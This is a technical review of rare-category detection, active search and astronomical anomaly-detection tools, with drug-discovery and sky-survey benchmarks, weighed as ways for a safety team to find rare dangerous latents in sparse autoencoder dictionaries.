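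In the most striking result, Interleave searched a catalogue of 1,439,526 sky objects in seven classes and found a member of the smallest class, which had 24 members, after about 250 labels. Choosing at random from $N$ objects takes an average of $(N+1)/(K+1)$ labels to find one of $K$ members. For this class, that is 1,439,527 / 25, or about 58,000 labels. At one minute per label, Interleave would take about four hours and random choice about 960 hours.

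The catalogue may have been a fairly easy case because its classes reflected the shape and size of the objects, which 26 measurements per object probably capture well. Interleave also did well on Shuttle, a dataset of Space Shuttle sensor readings, where it found all seven classes in five rounds, compared with 11 for the next best method, low likelihood. But on Abalone, a noisy dataset of shellfish measurements, random choice worked best in the long run.

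### Looking for a jump in density

Interleave's performance depends on how well its mixture model fits the data. He and Carbonell (2007), in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection*, don't use a mixture model. They point out that outliers are usually scattered, while members of a rare category tend to resemble one another. A rare category can therefore form a tight cluster even among ordinary items, and the density of items changes abruptly at the cluster's edge.

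For one rare class that makes up a share $p$ of $n$ items, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate the size of the class as $K = np$.
2. Measure the distance from every item to its $K$th nearest neighbour, and call the smallest of these distances $r'$. This is roughly the size of the tightest clump of $K$ items.
3. For each item $x_i$, count the items within distance $r'$ and call the count $n_i$.
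4. Give each item a score equal to the largest drop in this count between it and any item nearby:

$$s_i = \max_{x_j \in NN(x_i,\, t r')} (n_i - n_j)$$

5. Ask the analyst about the item with the highest score. If it is not in the rare class, increase $t$ by one and repeat from step 4.

$NN(x_i, tr')$ is the set of items within distance $tr'$ of $x_i$, and $t$ starts at 1. An item with many neighbors scores high only if a nearby item has far fewer. If an item has 12 others within $r'$ and a nearby item has only 2, the first item's score is at least 10. If all the nearby items have 11 or 12, its score is at most 1.

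When there are several rare classes, the method computes a separate $r'$ for each and starts with the smallest. It also skips items very close to ones the analyst has already labelled, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same class.

He and Carbonell prove that the method works under three main assumptions: the rare class is spread evenly through a small ball, the density of the majority class changes slowly from place to place, and the user knows the size of the rare class. Given enough data, the method will then reach an item that has at least a one in three chance of belonging to the rare class.

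"Enough data" is a lot. One of the theorem's conditions requires $n$ to be at least about $\ln(3/\delta)/(2p^2)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For a class that makes up one item in 10,000 and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 200 million items, many more than the 12 million alive latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. However, the method worked on much smaller datasets than the theorem asks for. These are the numbers of labels each method needed to find every class (or, in the dataset with a single rare class, to find that one):

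| Dataset | Items | Classes | Smallest class | Nearest-neighbour method | Interleave | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial: one small clump in a Gaussian | 1,010 | 2 | 10 items | 3 | 35 | 101 |
| Artificial: four letters on an X | 3,541 | 5 | 79 items | 5 | 1,190 | 83 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 20 | 0.34% | 125 | 280 | 483 |
| Shuttle (a sample) | 4,515 | 7 | 0.13% | 87 | 140 | 512 |

Interleave did far worse than random choice on the letter dataset. He and Carbonell suggest that some letters lay in areas where X was also dense, so the component for X absorbed them. A dictionary could have the same problem if a dangerous latent lies among many harmless latents on the same subject.

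The nearest-neighbour method had an advantage in these tests because it was given the size of every rare class. Interleave was given only the number of classes, and random choice needs neither. When He and Carbonell gave the nearest-neighbour method sizes that were wrong by up to 20%, the results barely changed. On Abalone, for instance, it needed one extra label when the sizes were understated by 10%.

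### Active search

Rare category detection only aims for the first example of each class. A safety team that has found one dangerous latent will usually want the related ones too. Finding as many members of a valuable class as possible is called active search, and Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, work out what an ideal search would do. They count the targets found among the judged items $\mathcal{D}$:

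$$u(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_i y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is a target and 0 otherwise. If the budget allows $T$ judgements, the best next item is the one that gives the highest expected total at the end:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathcal{D}_T) \mid x, \mathcal{D}\right]$$

This expectation assumes that all later choices are also the best possible. When only one judgement is left, the rule picks the item most likely to be a target. Earlier in the search, judging a less likely item can be better because the answer gives information about other items.

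Garnett and colleagues illustrate this with three items, of which the searcher can check only two. There is a 40% chance that items A and B are both targets; otherwise neither is. Item C has an independent 50% chance of being a target. A greedy search, which always checks the most likely target, starts with C and then tries A, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 targets. Starting with A is better. If A is a target, the searcher checks B next and finds both. Otherwise, the searcher checks C. The expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

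Garnett and colleagues prove that a search that looks a few steps ahead can do worse than one that looks further ahead by an arbitrarily large factor. But looking ahead takes a lot of computation, because the number of cases grows roughly as $(2n)^\ell$ for $n$ items and $\ell$ steps. With 12 million latents, looking two steps ahead involves nearly 600 trillion cases.

*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) proves that no algorithm with a practical (polynomial) running time can guarantee any fixed fraction of the ideal search's expected finds. The proof uses a pool in which a small secret set of items encodes the location of a large group of targets. The ideal search can find the secret set, but a practical algorithm almost certainly won't. This is a worst case, and practical algorithms may do much better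 on real data.

Their approximation, efficient nonmyopic search (ENS), assumes that after the next judgement, the analyst will spend the whole remaining budget on a single batch. The best batch is then easy to find, because it consists of the items most likely to be targets. If $m$ judgements will remain after this one, the score of an item is

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid x, \mathcal{D}) + \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\sum_{\text{top } m} \Pr(y'=1 \mid x', \mathcal{D} \cup \{(x,y)\})\right]$$

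The first term is the chance that $x$ is a target. The second is the expected number of targets in the final batch, averaged over the two possible labels for $x$. Early in a search $m$ is large, so informative items score well. As the budget runs out, the second term shrinks and the search becomes greedy.

Jiang and colleagues tested ENS on 120 drug discovery problems. Each pool held about 100,000 compounds presumed inactive and between 200 and 1,488 compounds known to bind to a particular protein. With 500 judgements and one standard chemical description of the compounds, ENS found an average of 303 active compounds and greedy search found 289. A classifier trained on a random 5% of the pool, about 5,000 labels, found 189 in its top 500 choices. Most of the benefit therefore came from updating after each answer, and looking ahead increased the number of compounds found by about 5%.

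Looking ahead matters more when the targets fall into several separate groups. In *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024) searched a collection of images for three types of clothing, starting from one known target. With 100 judgements, greedy search found 52 targets on average, while ENS, which looks ahead, found 88. Greedy search tends to get stuck in the first group it finds. A safety team using it could collect dozens of latents about weapons and none about fraud.

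AI analysts could judge many candidates at once, but the search can't use the answers from a batch until the batch is finished. On ten of the drug problems, Jiang and colleagues found that their best batch method made 295 finds with single judgements and 264 with batches of 100, while greedy search fell from 270 to 208. They also warn that looking ahead may harm the search if the probability model is wrong.

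### Rewarding variety

The count of targets treats the hundredth find in a class as equal to the first in a new one. Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, replace it with

$$u(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{c} \log(1 + m_c)$$

where $m_c$ is the number of finds in valuable class $c$. The first find in a class adds 0.69 and the tenth adds less than 0.1. They prove that this problem is as hard to approximate as ordinary active search, and design a method that looks ahead in a similar way to ENS.

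In a drug search with 14 valuable classes, the method that rewards variety scored 31.5 on this measure and ENS scored 17.0. Seeking variety reduces the total number of finds. In a search with nine valuable classes and 500 judgements, ENS found 415 active compounds, while a version of the method with square-root rewards found 304 but spread them more evenly. That trade is probably worthwhile when searching for unforeseen dangers, because a team learns more from finding one latent for each of ten dangers than from finding ten for the same danger.

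Nguyen and Garnett also ran the nearest-neighbour method, which came last or second to last in seven of eight tasks. The comparison is a little unfair, because He and Carbonell designed the method to find one example per class, while the logarithmic measure also increases with further examples from the same class. He and Carbonell's method needs the class sizes and Nguyen and Garnett's needs the number of classes, neither of which a safety team has.

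### Searching very large pools

Most of these methods rescore the whole pool after every judgement or batch, which is slow with millions of items. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to approximate ENS and ran it on 6.7 million molecules, of which 0.03% were targets. Each choice took about 37 minutes, compared with an estimated 10 hours for ENS. The network found about 40 targets in 100 judgements, compared with 37 for greedy search and an expected 0.03 for random choice. The pool was a little over half the size of the set of alive latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

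SEALS, the method Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) present in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, avoids scoring most of the pool by considering only the nearest neighbours of items that already have labels. Each time the analyst labels an item, the program adds that item's neighbours to the candidates. With 100 neighbours per item and 2,000 labels, there are at most 200,000 candidates, however large the pool is.

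In a pool of about 640,000 images, SEALS found 74.2% of the members of each rare concept on average while examining only 6% of the pool. A full search found 74.5%. In a pool of 10 billion images, SEALS examined less than 0.1% and finished each round in seconds on one machine, whereas the full search took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores.

SEALS needs examples to start from, and Coleman and colleagues gave it five for each concept. It did better on concepts whose images formed connected groups, such as "monster truck", than on scattered ones, such as "electric blue". SEALS can't reach a group of targets unless a chain of neighbours connects it to a labelled item.

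### Too many classes in a dictionary

No one appears to have published a run of Interleave, the nearest-neighbour method, active search or SEALS on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, though some of the pieces have been published. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts all of a dictionary's decoder directions into 512 or 768 groups, which is similar to Interleave's first step, but it has no analyst who labels members and triggers a new sorting. *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback* (Kumar, 2025) uses an agent's comparisons between items to recover the dictionary itself, which is a different problem from finding rare members of it. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) applies active search to discovery by AI agents. We can therefore only infer whether any of the four algorithms would work on latents.

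The biggest obstacle for rare category detection is probably the number of classes. The datasets above had at most 20, whereas a dictionary has latents for place names, programming errors, legal citations and a vast number of other things, most of which are also rare. Seeing one member of every class takes at least one label per class. If the 12 million alive latents formed classes of ten on average, that would be 1.2 million labels, or 20,000 hours at one minute each. The nearest-neighbour method also relies on the majority being smooth, but splitting creates tight clumps of harmless latents all over the dictionary, like the eleven for San Francisco, and each clump would look like a rare category.

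Active search avoids this problem by treating everything outside the class of interest as a single majority. But the analyst then has to define the target and usually supply an example. A broad definition such as "could help someone cause serious harm" might be enough, as long as the analyst can apply it consistently.

Unknown class sizes are also a problem for the nearest-neighbour method. An error of 20% in the size estimate did little harm, but a team guessing how many latents concern deception could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Garnett and colleagues also describe active surveying, which estimates how common a class is, but that also requires labels. Some classes may be tiny. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) looked for toxicity latents by running offensive words through dictionaries for two models, taking the latents that fired most strongly or most often, and discarding irrelevant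 ones by hand. This left three to eight in each layer. SEALS started from five examples, which might be most of a class that small, and a class with only one latent has no clump to detect.

### Distances in thousands of dimensions

Pelleg and Moore used tables with between 7 and 33 columns, but a decoder direction for Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers. In that many dimensions, a Gaussian with no simplifying assumptions would need about 8.4 million parameters to describe its shape, so Interleave would need either much simpler components or a way to compress the directions first.

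Distances are also less informative in high dimensions. Two random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions are almost always between 1.38 and 1.45 apart, so the nearest unrelated vector is barely closer than the rest. Small differences then decide which items are neighbours, and a few items, called hubs, become near neighbours of many others.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models. They took the final-layer activations for 50,000 short texts from each of three datasets and counted a text as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. Hubs appeared in all five models, and the ones they inspected were close to texts with quite different meanings. When they compared the models' vocabulary entries instead, most of the top hubs were junk, such as long runs of spaces.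 In a search, a hub with a wrong label could spread the error to hundreds of unrelated items. Nielsen and colleagues recommend correcting for hubs before making such comparisons, and several methods exist. They did not test decoder directions, which might have more or fewer hubs.

These methods can still work in high dimensions, however. Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 1 apart, clearly closer than the background distance of about 1.4. The latents may also lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses a method that estimates the surface's number of dimensions from how quickly a latent's neighbour count grows with the search radius. If that number were 20, for example, the task would be much closer to the ones on which these algorithms succeeded.

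### Are dangerous latents neighbours?

All of these methods rely on similar items having similar labels. The simple model behind many active search experiments makes this explicit. It estimates the probability that an item is a target as

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{\gamma + \text{labelled neighbours that are targets}}{1 + \text{labelled neighbours}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the assumed share of targets in the pool. If $\gamma$ is one in 10,000, a latent with no labelled neighbours gets a probability of 0.0001. A single dangerous neighbour raises it to about 0.5. So if dangerous latents are neighbours, one find leads quickly to the next. If they are scattered, each find sends the analyst to a group of harmless latents, and the search may do no better than chance.

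There is some evidence that latents cluster by meaning. Templeton and colleagues found that a latent's nearest neighbours consistently had related meanings. The neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, included latents for other places in San Francisco. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and Baek (2024) found that latents that tend to fire together also lie together in space, at a coarse scale, far more than they would by chance. Latents for mathematics and code, for example, form a region of their own. However, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found no meaningful clusters among the decoder directions of autoencoders trained on text embeddings. The difference in data may explain the disagreement.

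Even if latents cluster by subject, the dangerous ones would be spread across many clusters. A latent for forged invoices may be next to one for ordinary invoices, and a latent for nerve agents next to one for pesticides. The absorption that Chanin and colleagues found would spread them further, since it moves part of a general concept such as deception into latents for particular subjects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports a related problem with concepts that vary continuously and so form a curved surface in the model's activations. Autoencoders cover such a surface with many small, partly redundant latents, and no single latent shows its overall shape. A search could perhaps move from one of these latents to the next, as SEALS moves between neighbouring images, but only if the latents are close enough together.

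This could be checked without running a search. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* measures how tightly a set of latents $\mathcal{F}$ clusters by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of their decoder directions $w_i$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{2}{|\mathcal{F}|(|\mathcal{F}|-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

Dividing this by the same average for the other latents in the layer gives a ratio, which is above 1 if the set is more tightly clustered than the rest. The paper applies the ratio to latents that respond to single tokens, but a team could apply it to latents it has already judged dangerous. The average could mislead, though, because twelve latents in four tight groups of three would have a low average even though each had two dangerous neighbours. For active search, a more useful number is how often a dangerous latent's nearest neighbours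 are also dangerous. Even if this is rare when latents are compared by decoder direction, it might be common when they are compared by their labels, which another model could turn into embeddings. The labels for forged invoices and forged passports, for example, are likely to have similar embeddings even if the latents' decoder directions are not similar.

### Searching activations instead

A search could also rank the activations at individual tokens, which would avoid relying on a latent's label. SEALS would be the natural choice because the pools would be very large. But a dangerous feature would have little effect on the distance between two tokens. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, up to 300 latents fire on an average token, and most of them concern the subject, grammar and position of the text. Two tokens that share one dangerous latent but differ in most of the others will usually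 be far apart. Coleman and colleagues could find rare concepts by distance because they used a network trained to recognise objects, whose embeddings put images of the same thing close together. A search through activations would need a representation that does the same for examples of dangerous behaviour.

### Where a small label budget matters

A language model can label a million latents for about 200 dollars, so a first reading of the whole dictionary doesn't need a clever search. Expert judgement is much scarcer. In the earlier invented example, a grader flagged about 121,000 latents, of which 1,140 were really dangerous. An expert who read 500 of the flagged latents at random would find about five dangerous ones. In drug discovery pools of similar size and make-up, ENS found about 300 targets in 500 judgements.

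Active search therefore looks most promising as a second stage, to decide which flagged latents an expert should read first. But 300 finds is probably too much to expect, because chemists have spent decades refining their descriptions of molecules so that compounds with similar descriptions tend to behave alike, and all the targets in each of those searches bound to the same protein. The flagged latents would concern many different dangers, so Nguyen and Garnett's version, which rewards variety, probably fits better. A team could test it on flagged latents that experts have already judged, by hiding the judgements and counting how many must be revealed to find the dangerous ones.

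## How do astronomers find unexpected objects in sky surveys?

Active search works best when the analyst can define the target and start from an example. Astronomers often can do neither, because they hope to find kinds of objects that nobody has seen before. They instead use active anomaly detection, in which a program ranks objects by how unusual they are, an expert judges those at the top, and the program uses the judgements to rerank the rest. One such search covered almost 100 million images, about three times the number of latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

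### The isolation forest

Many of these programs start with an isolation forest, which scores each object by how few random cuts it takes to separate it from all the others. The data is a table with a row for each object and a column for each measurement, such as brightness. Kornilov, Korolev and colleagues (2024), in *Coniferest*, describe how the program builds one tree of the forest:

1. Choose a column at random, then a random cutting point between the lowest and highest values in it.
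2. Split the objects into those below the cut and those above it.
3. Repeat within each group until every object is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

Suppose a column holds the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The first cut has a 97% chance of falling between 4 and 100, which isolates the last object at once. The object with the value 3 always needs at least two cuts. A single tree depends heavily on luck, so the program builds hundreds and averages the depth at which each object ends up alone. The score of an object $x$ is

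$$s(x) = -2^{-\bar{d}(x)/c(N)}, \qquad c(N) = 2\,(H(N) - 1)$$

where $\bar{d}(x)$ is the average depth, $N$ is the number of objects, and $H(N)$ is the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}$. The constant $c(N)$ is roughly the depth one would expect for a typical object. Scores close to −1 belong to the most unusual objects and scores close to 0 to the most ordinary. With 256 objects, $c(N)$ is about 10.2, so an object that takes 4 cuts on average scores −0.76 and one that takes 15 scores −0.36.

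The method suits large surveys because it doesn't have to model what is normal or calculate the distance between every pair of objects (Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues, 2019, *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries*).

### Why artefacts rise to the top

An isolation forest finds rare combinations of measurements, and faults in a telescope or its software produce many of these. Malanchev, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly detection in the Zwicky Transient Facility DR3*, used four algorithms to pick 277 outliers from a survey that records how the brightness of objects changes over time. An expert examined them and found that 188 (68%) were bogus. Some came from errors in image processing, others from a known asteroid overlapping a star. Another 66 were objects that astronomers had already reported, and only 23 (8%) were in no catalogue.

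An important object may be only slightly unusual. Kornilov and colleagues give the example of a white dwarf star heavier than the Chandrasekhar limit, the greatest mass that theory allows for such a star. Even a small excess would be a major discovery if it exceeded the measurement error. Random cuts would take a long time to isolate this star, but they would almost immediately isolate a corrupted reading a thousand times too high.

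An expert's judgements can correct some of this. Ishida and colleagues tested a method that changes how much each part of the forest contributes to the score whenever the expert rejects an object. They applied it to 1,999 supernova records, and experts examined the top 40 objects in each ranking. The adjusted forest found about 80% more true anomalies than the fixed one.

### Four ways to use an expert's judgements

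Astronomaly, which Lochner and Bassett (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, starts with an anomaly ranking and lowers the scores of objects similar to those the expert found boring. The expert gives a few objects a relevance score from 0 to 5. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees trained on those examples, then predicts the relevance $U$ of every other object. The program combines the prediction with the original anomaly score $S$, which here is higher for more unusual objects:

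$$\hat{S} = S\,\tanh\!\left(\delta - 1 + \operatorname{arctanh}\tilde{U}\right), \qquad \tilde{U} = 0.1 + 0.85\,\frac{U}{5}, \qquad \delta = e^{\,d/d_0}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the object to its nearest labelled neighbour, and $d_0$ is the average of that distance over the dataset. An artefact that the expert gives a relevance of 0 keeps 10% of its anomaly score. Another object with a predicted relevance of 0 keeps 63% of its score if $d$ is half of $d_0$, and 95% if $d$ equals $d_0$. Rejecting an artefact therefore lowers the scores of objects very similar to it and barely changes scores in unexplored regions.

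Because $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, the expert's judgement can lower a score but never raise it. An interesting object with a low anomaly score can move up the list only when others move down.

Lochner and Bassett tested the tool on 61,578 galaxy images. They used volunteers' votes on which galaxies were odd in place of an expert's scores. With 200 labels, the tool roughly doubled the number of odd galaxies among the first 100 viewed. The measurements described only the galaxies' shapes, so a galaxy with an odd colour and an ordinary shape would not have stood out.

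If a neural network computes the measurements, astronomers don't have to choose them by hand. But the network places similar galaxies close together, so odd galaxies that resemble each other form groups in the middle of the data, where an anomaly ranking won't pick them out (Lochner 2026, *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning*).

*Astronomaly Protege* (Lochner and Rudnick, 2024) therefore drops the anomaly ranking. Protege shows an expert ten objects spread across the data, and the expert scores each from 1 to 5. Protege then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every other object and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Next, it shows the expert ten more objects with high predicted scores, high uncertainty or both.

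The researchers tested this on 1,031 radio sources, of which Lochner had marked 86 as interesting. In the first 100 sources viewed, Protege found 48 of the interesting ones, and Astronomaly found 32 using shape measurements. Ranking the sources by how many blobs of emission the cataloguing software needed to describe them found 20, and random choice would find about 8. Protege and Astronomaly used different measurements, so the gap between them doesn't come from the search method alone. But Astronomaly did poorly when the researchers gave it the neural network's measurements.

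PineForest, which Kornilov and colleagues include in their software, keeps the isolation forest but discards the trees that disagree with the expert. Each tree $t$ gets a score:

$$s(t) = \sum_{j} y_j\, d_t(x_j)$$

The depth of object $x_j$ in the tree is $d_t(x_j)$, and $y_j$ is −1 if the expert called the object an anomaly, 1 if the expert called it regular and 0 if it has no label. A tree that isolates a labelled anomaly after 3 cuts and a regular object after 9 scores 9 − 3 = 6. A tree that takes 8 cuts for the anomaly and 5 for the regular object scores 5 − 8 = −3. The program discards the trees with the lowest scores, perhaps 90% of them, and ranks the objects again with the remaining trees, whose random cuts happen to agree best with the expert's labels.

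*AnomalyMatch* (Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network directly on images rather than on a table of measurements. The training is semi-supervised, meaning that a few of the images have labels and many do not. The program makes a slightly altered copy of each unlabelled image, for example by flipping it. If the network classifies that copy with at least 95% confidence, the program uses the result as a provisional label. It then distorts the image much more heavily and trains the network to give the distorted version the same label. An expert corrects mistakes among the top-ranked images before the next round of training.

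Gómez and colleagues report that a type of artefact drops down the ranking after the expert has labelled only one or two examples. AnomalyMatch did about as well as Astronomaly overall on the volunteers' odd galaxies, but it found fewer of them near the top of the ranking, which is the part an expert has time to read.

### A search of 99.6 million Hubble images

O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) report the largest test of AnomalyMatch in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*. They started with three images of edge-on protoplanetary disks, the dusty disks around young stars in which planets form. Early rounds also turned up merging galaxies and gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of one galaxy bends the light of another into an arc or ring. The researchers added these to the anomalies, and the labelled set grew to 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary images. Scoring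 the whole archive took two and a half days.

They then looked at the 5,000 images with the highest scores, or one in 20,000. Nearly three-quarters were duplicates, largely because the source catalogue had broken many large objects into several entries. That left 1,339 objects for one expert to classify:

- 629 were merging or interacting galaxies.
- 140 were gravitational lenses or candidates, of which 86 were new.
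- 163 were ordinary.
- 43 fitted no known class.

The researchers found no mention in the literature of 810 of the 1,339 objects. ESA/Hubble's press release, *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026), gives the total as "nearly 1400 anomalous objects", but excluding the ordinary objects leaves 1,176.

This is a lot of discoveries for 1,400 labels and 5,000 images, but none was a new example of the search's original target, edge-on disks. The search returned two of these, and both were already known. O'Ryan and Gómez point out that the known disks had gone into the training set and that Hubble seldom observed such disks through the filter they used. Another likely reason is that most of the labelled anomalies were by then other kinds of object, and 178 of the 375 were mergers. A safety team that started with a very rare danger and added whatever else looked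 worrying could likewise end up with a long list of common dangers.

The search's recall is also unknown, because nobody has examined the other 99.6 million images to see how many anomalies they contain.

### Three tools on the same data

Until 2026, it was hard to choose between search tools because researchers had tested them on different data. In *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, Sreejith and Nichol (2026) tested Astronomaly, Protege and PineForest on the same tables of measurements. They left out AnomalyMatch because it learns directly from images, so they could not easily have separated the effect of the search method from the effect of the measurements.

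One table covered 430,431 light curves (records of an object's brightness over time), and the targets were variable stars. The other covered 283,354 galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope, and the targets were merging or disturbed galaxies. Each tool received 100 judgements and re-ranked the objects after each one. The researchers then checked the next 100 objects on each list without training the tools further.

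| | Protege | PineForest | Astronomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curves: targets in the first 100 | 83 | 78 | 38 |
| Light curves: artefacts in the first 100 | 14 | 20 | 54 |
| Light curves: targets in the next 100 | 86 | 56 | 3 |
| Light curves: artefacts in the next 100 | 9 | 20 | 97 |
| Images: targets in the first 100 | 19 | 70 | 29 |
| Images: targets in the next 100 | 22 | 43 | 23 |

Protege came first on the light curves and last on the images, so a team that had compared the tools only on light curves would have chosen the worst one for the images. On the light curves, 97 of Astronomaly's next 100 suggestions were artefacts, even though it had just been given 54 labelled examples of them. This may be partly because, under its formula, each rejection mostly affects close lookalikes, so new kinds of artefact can keep appearing if the dataset contains many.

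PineForest and Astronomaly use different software to build the initial isolation forest, and their starting rankings differed greatly. For a sample of 50 RR Lyrae stars, a type of pulsating star, the median starting rank was 57 in PineForest's version and 1,199 in the version that Astronomaly and Protege used. PineForest's success on the light curves therefore does not show that its tree-filtering is better than Astronomaly's formula by the same margin.

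Sreejith and Nichol used those 50 stars to test how well the tools use examples of a specific target. They gave each tool 15 other RR Lyrae stars as labelled examples, then 100 judgements. The median rank of the 50 stars started at 1,199 with both Protege and Astronomaly, and improved to 34.5 with Protege but only to 665.5 with Astronomaly. With PineForest it improved from 57 to 34.5. Of the first 100 objects on Astronomaly's new list, 90 were artefacts.

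### When earlier labels don't help

One might expect a tool to do better if it starts with 100 labels from an earlier search. Sreejith and Nichol tried every combination of tool and label source. The table shows how many targets each tool found in its next 100 judgements:

| Data | Tool | No earlier labels | PineForest's labels | Astronomaly's labels | Protege's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
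| Light curves | Protege | 83 | 80 | 88 | 88 |
| Light curves | PineForest | 78 | 54 | 50 | 56 |
| Light curves | Astronomaly | 38 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Images | Protege | 19 | 30 | 15 | 22 |
| Images | PineForest | 70 | 62 | 60 | 54 |
| Images | Astronomaly | 29 | 17 | 11 | 23 |

In 14 of the 18 combinations, the tool found fewer targets than it had with no earlier labels. Some of the drop may be harmless, since the first search may have already found the easiest targets and left harder ones for the second. But Protege's results on images suggest that the mix of labels matters too. It did best with PineForest's labels, which included 70 targets, and worst with Astronomaly's, which included 29. Sreejith and Nichol suggest that Protege's statistical model needs many positive examples when there are many measurements per object.

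Labels from an old search are therefore worth testing before a safety team relies on them. If an earlier search labeled 95 latents harmless and 5 dangerous, a new search might do better starting without those labels.

All of these tests used fairly common targets. Sreejith and Nichol chose merging and disturbed galaxies partly because they were common enough that scarcity wouldn't dominate the comparison between tools. The figures therefore show how quickly each tool adapts to an expert once it has found some targets. They give little evidence about targets as rare as one item in 10,000, where a tool might go through its first 100 judgements without finding any.

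### Cleaning the data and checking the finds

The researchers cleaned the Euclid images extensively before the comparison. They used quality measurements from the catalogue to reduce about 378,000 sources to 326,642. Many artefacts remained, including saturated stars, asteroid trails and ghost images caused by reflections. To remove these, they ran an isolation forest, labelled the top 5% of its ranking and trained a classifier on the labels to find other artefacts in the rest. Along with some further checks by eye, this removed another 43,288 objects, or 13.3% of the 326,642.

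The top 5% of 326,642 objects is about 16,300. If the researchers judged each one separately, cleaning the data took more judgements than the search that followed.

For that search, Sreejith and Nichol combined two tools, Protege and PineForest. Sreejith had labelled 1,800 images with Protege when the Gaussian process began to run out of memory on their laptop. She then gave those labels to PineForest and went through another 8,200 images. She marked 799 of the 10,000 images as unusual.

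Both researchers then inspected the finds again. Of the 35 objects that Sreejith had first classed as possible lenses, they kept 25 and rejected 10, reclassifying five of those as ring galaxies. They also reclassified four supposed ring galaxies as possible lenses. They considered 12 of the final 29 convincing. All 12 were already known, but nine of the 17 less certain candidates were missing from the lens catalogues they checked.

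The second inspection changed the lens list considerably, but it could only correct mistakes among the candidates already found. Sreejith alone had labelled the 10,000 images, so if she missed a faint lens the first time, the second inspection would not have recovered it. The remaining candidates could also still be wrong. For one of them, another team's measurements of distance and mass suggested that it was just two galaxies that line up. Similarly, even when many analysts agree on the label of a dangerous-looking latent, researchers still need to test whether it causes the behaviour.

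Experts also disagree about what is interesting. Lochner and Rudnick each scored the same 100 radio sources after several conversations about what they were looking for. Their scores had a correlation of 0.70, and 12% differed by more than one point on the five-point scale. Some of the disagreements were useful because they showed where the two had different scientific interests. Protege also gave high scores to a few sources that the researchers had scored low, and when the researchers looked again, they agreed that some deserved attention.

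### What would be an artefact in a dictionary?

These results all come from stars and galaxies, so they apply to latents only by analogy. To run an isolation forest on a dictionary, a team would need to measure properties of each latent, such as how often and how strongly it fires, at which positions in a text, and how well its label predicts its firing. The latents ranked most anomalous would probably be those that fire on nearly every token, respond to a token's position instead of its meaning, or have no coherent pattern.

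Such a ranking could be lopsided, favoring latents that fire often over those that rarely fire. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, fewer than 300 of about 12 million alive latents fire on an average token, so the average latent fires on less than one token in 40,000. A random cut would isolate a latent that fires on 90% of tokens almost at once, because its firing rate is so far above the average. But on a scale from 0 to 1, a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens is practically indistinguishable from the average. Using the logarithm of the firing rate would separate the two, but it would also spread out the latents that barely fire because their training failed, making some of them look unusual too.

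A program can find always-on and positional latents by counting where they fire. Incoherent latents are harder to find. One could copy the Euclid procedure by having experts label the junk at the top of a ranking and training a classifier on those labels, but the similar classifier Kim and colleagues trained for latents was not very reliable.

Both fields may also have a problem with duplicates. One galaxy filled several rows of the Hubble catalogue, and a common concept can similarly split into many latents. Grouping latents with very similar directions before showing them to an analyst could save a lot of reading. The analyst would still need to be able to open each group and inspect its latents separately, because two latents with similar directions may differ in whether they are dangerous.

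Any filter can also discard the objects the search is meant to find. Lochner and Rudnick reduced their radio catalogue from 608,595 sources to 6,161, mainly by requiring at least four blobs of emission per source. This removed a ring of star formation that they would have liked to study, because its nearly perfect circular shape could be described with fewer than four. A rule that drops latents with too few excerpts for a reliable label would also remove the rarest latents. Dropping every always-on latent is also risky, since a hidden disposition that affects all of a model's conversations might appear as a latent that fires constantly. It would be safer to set such latents aside and have an analyst read a sample of them.

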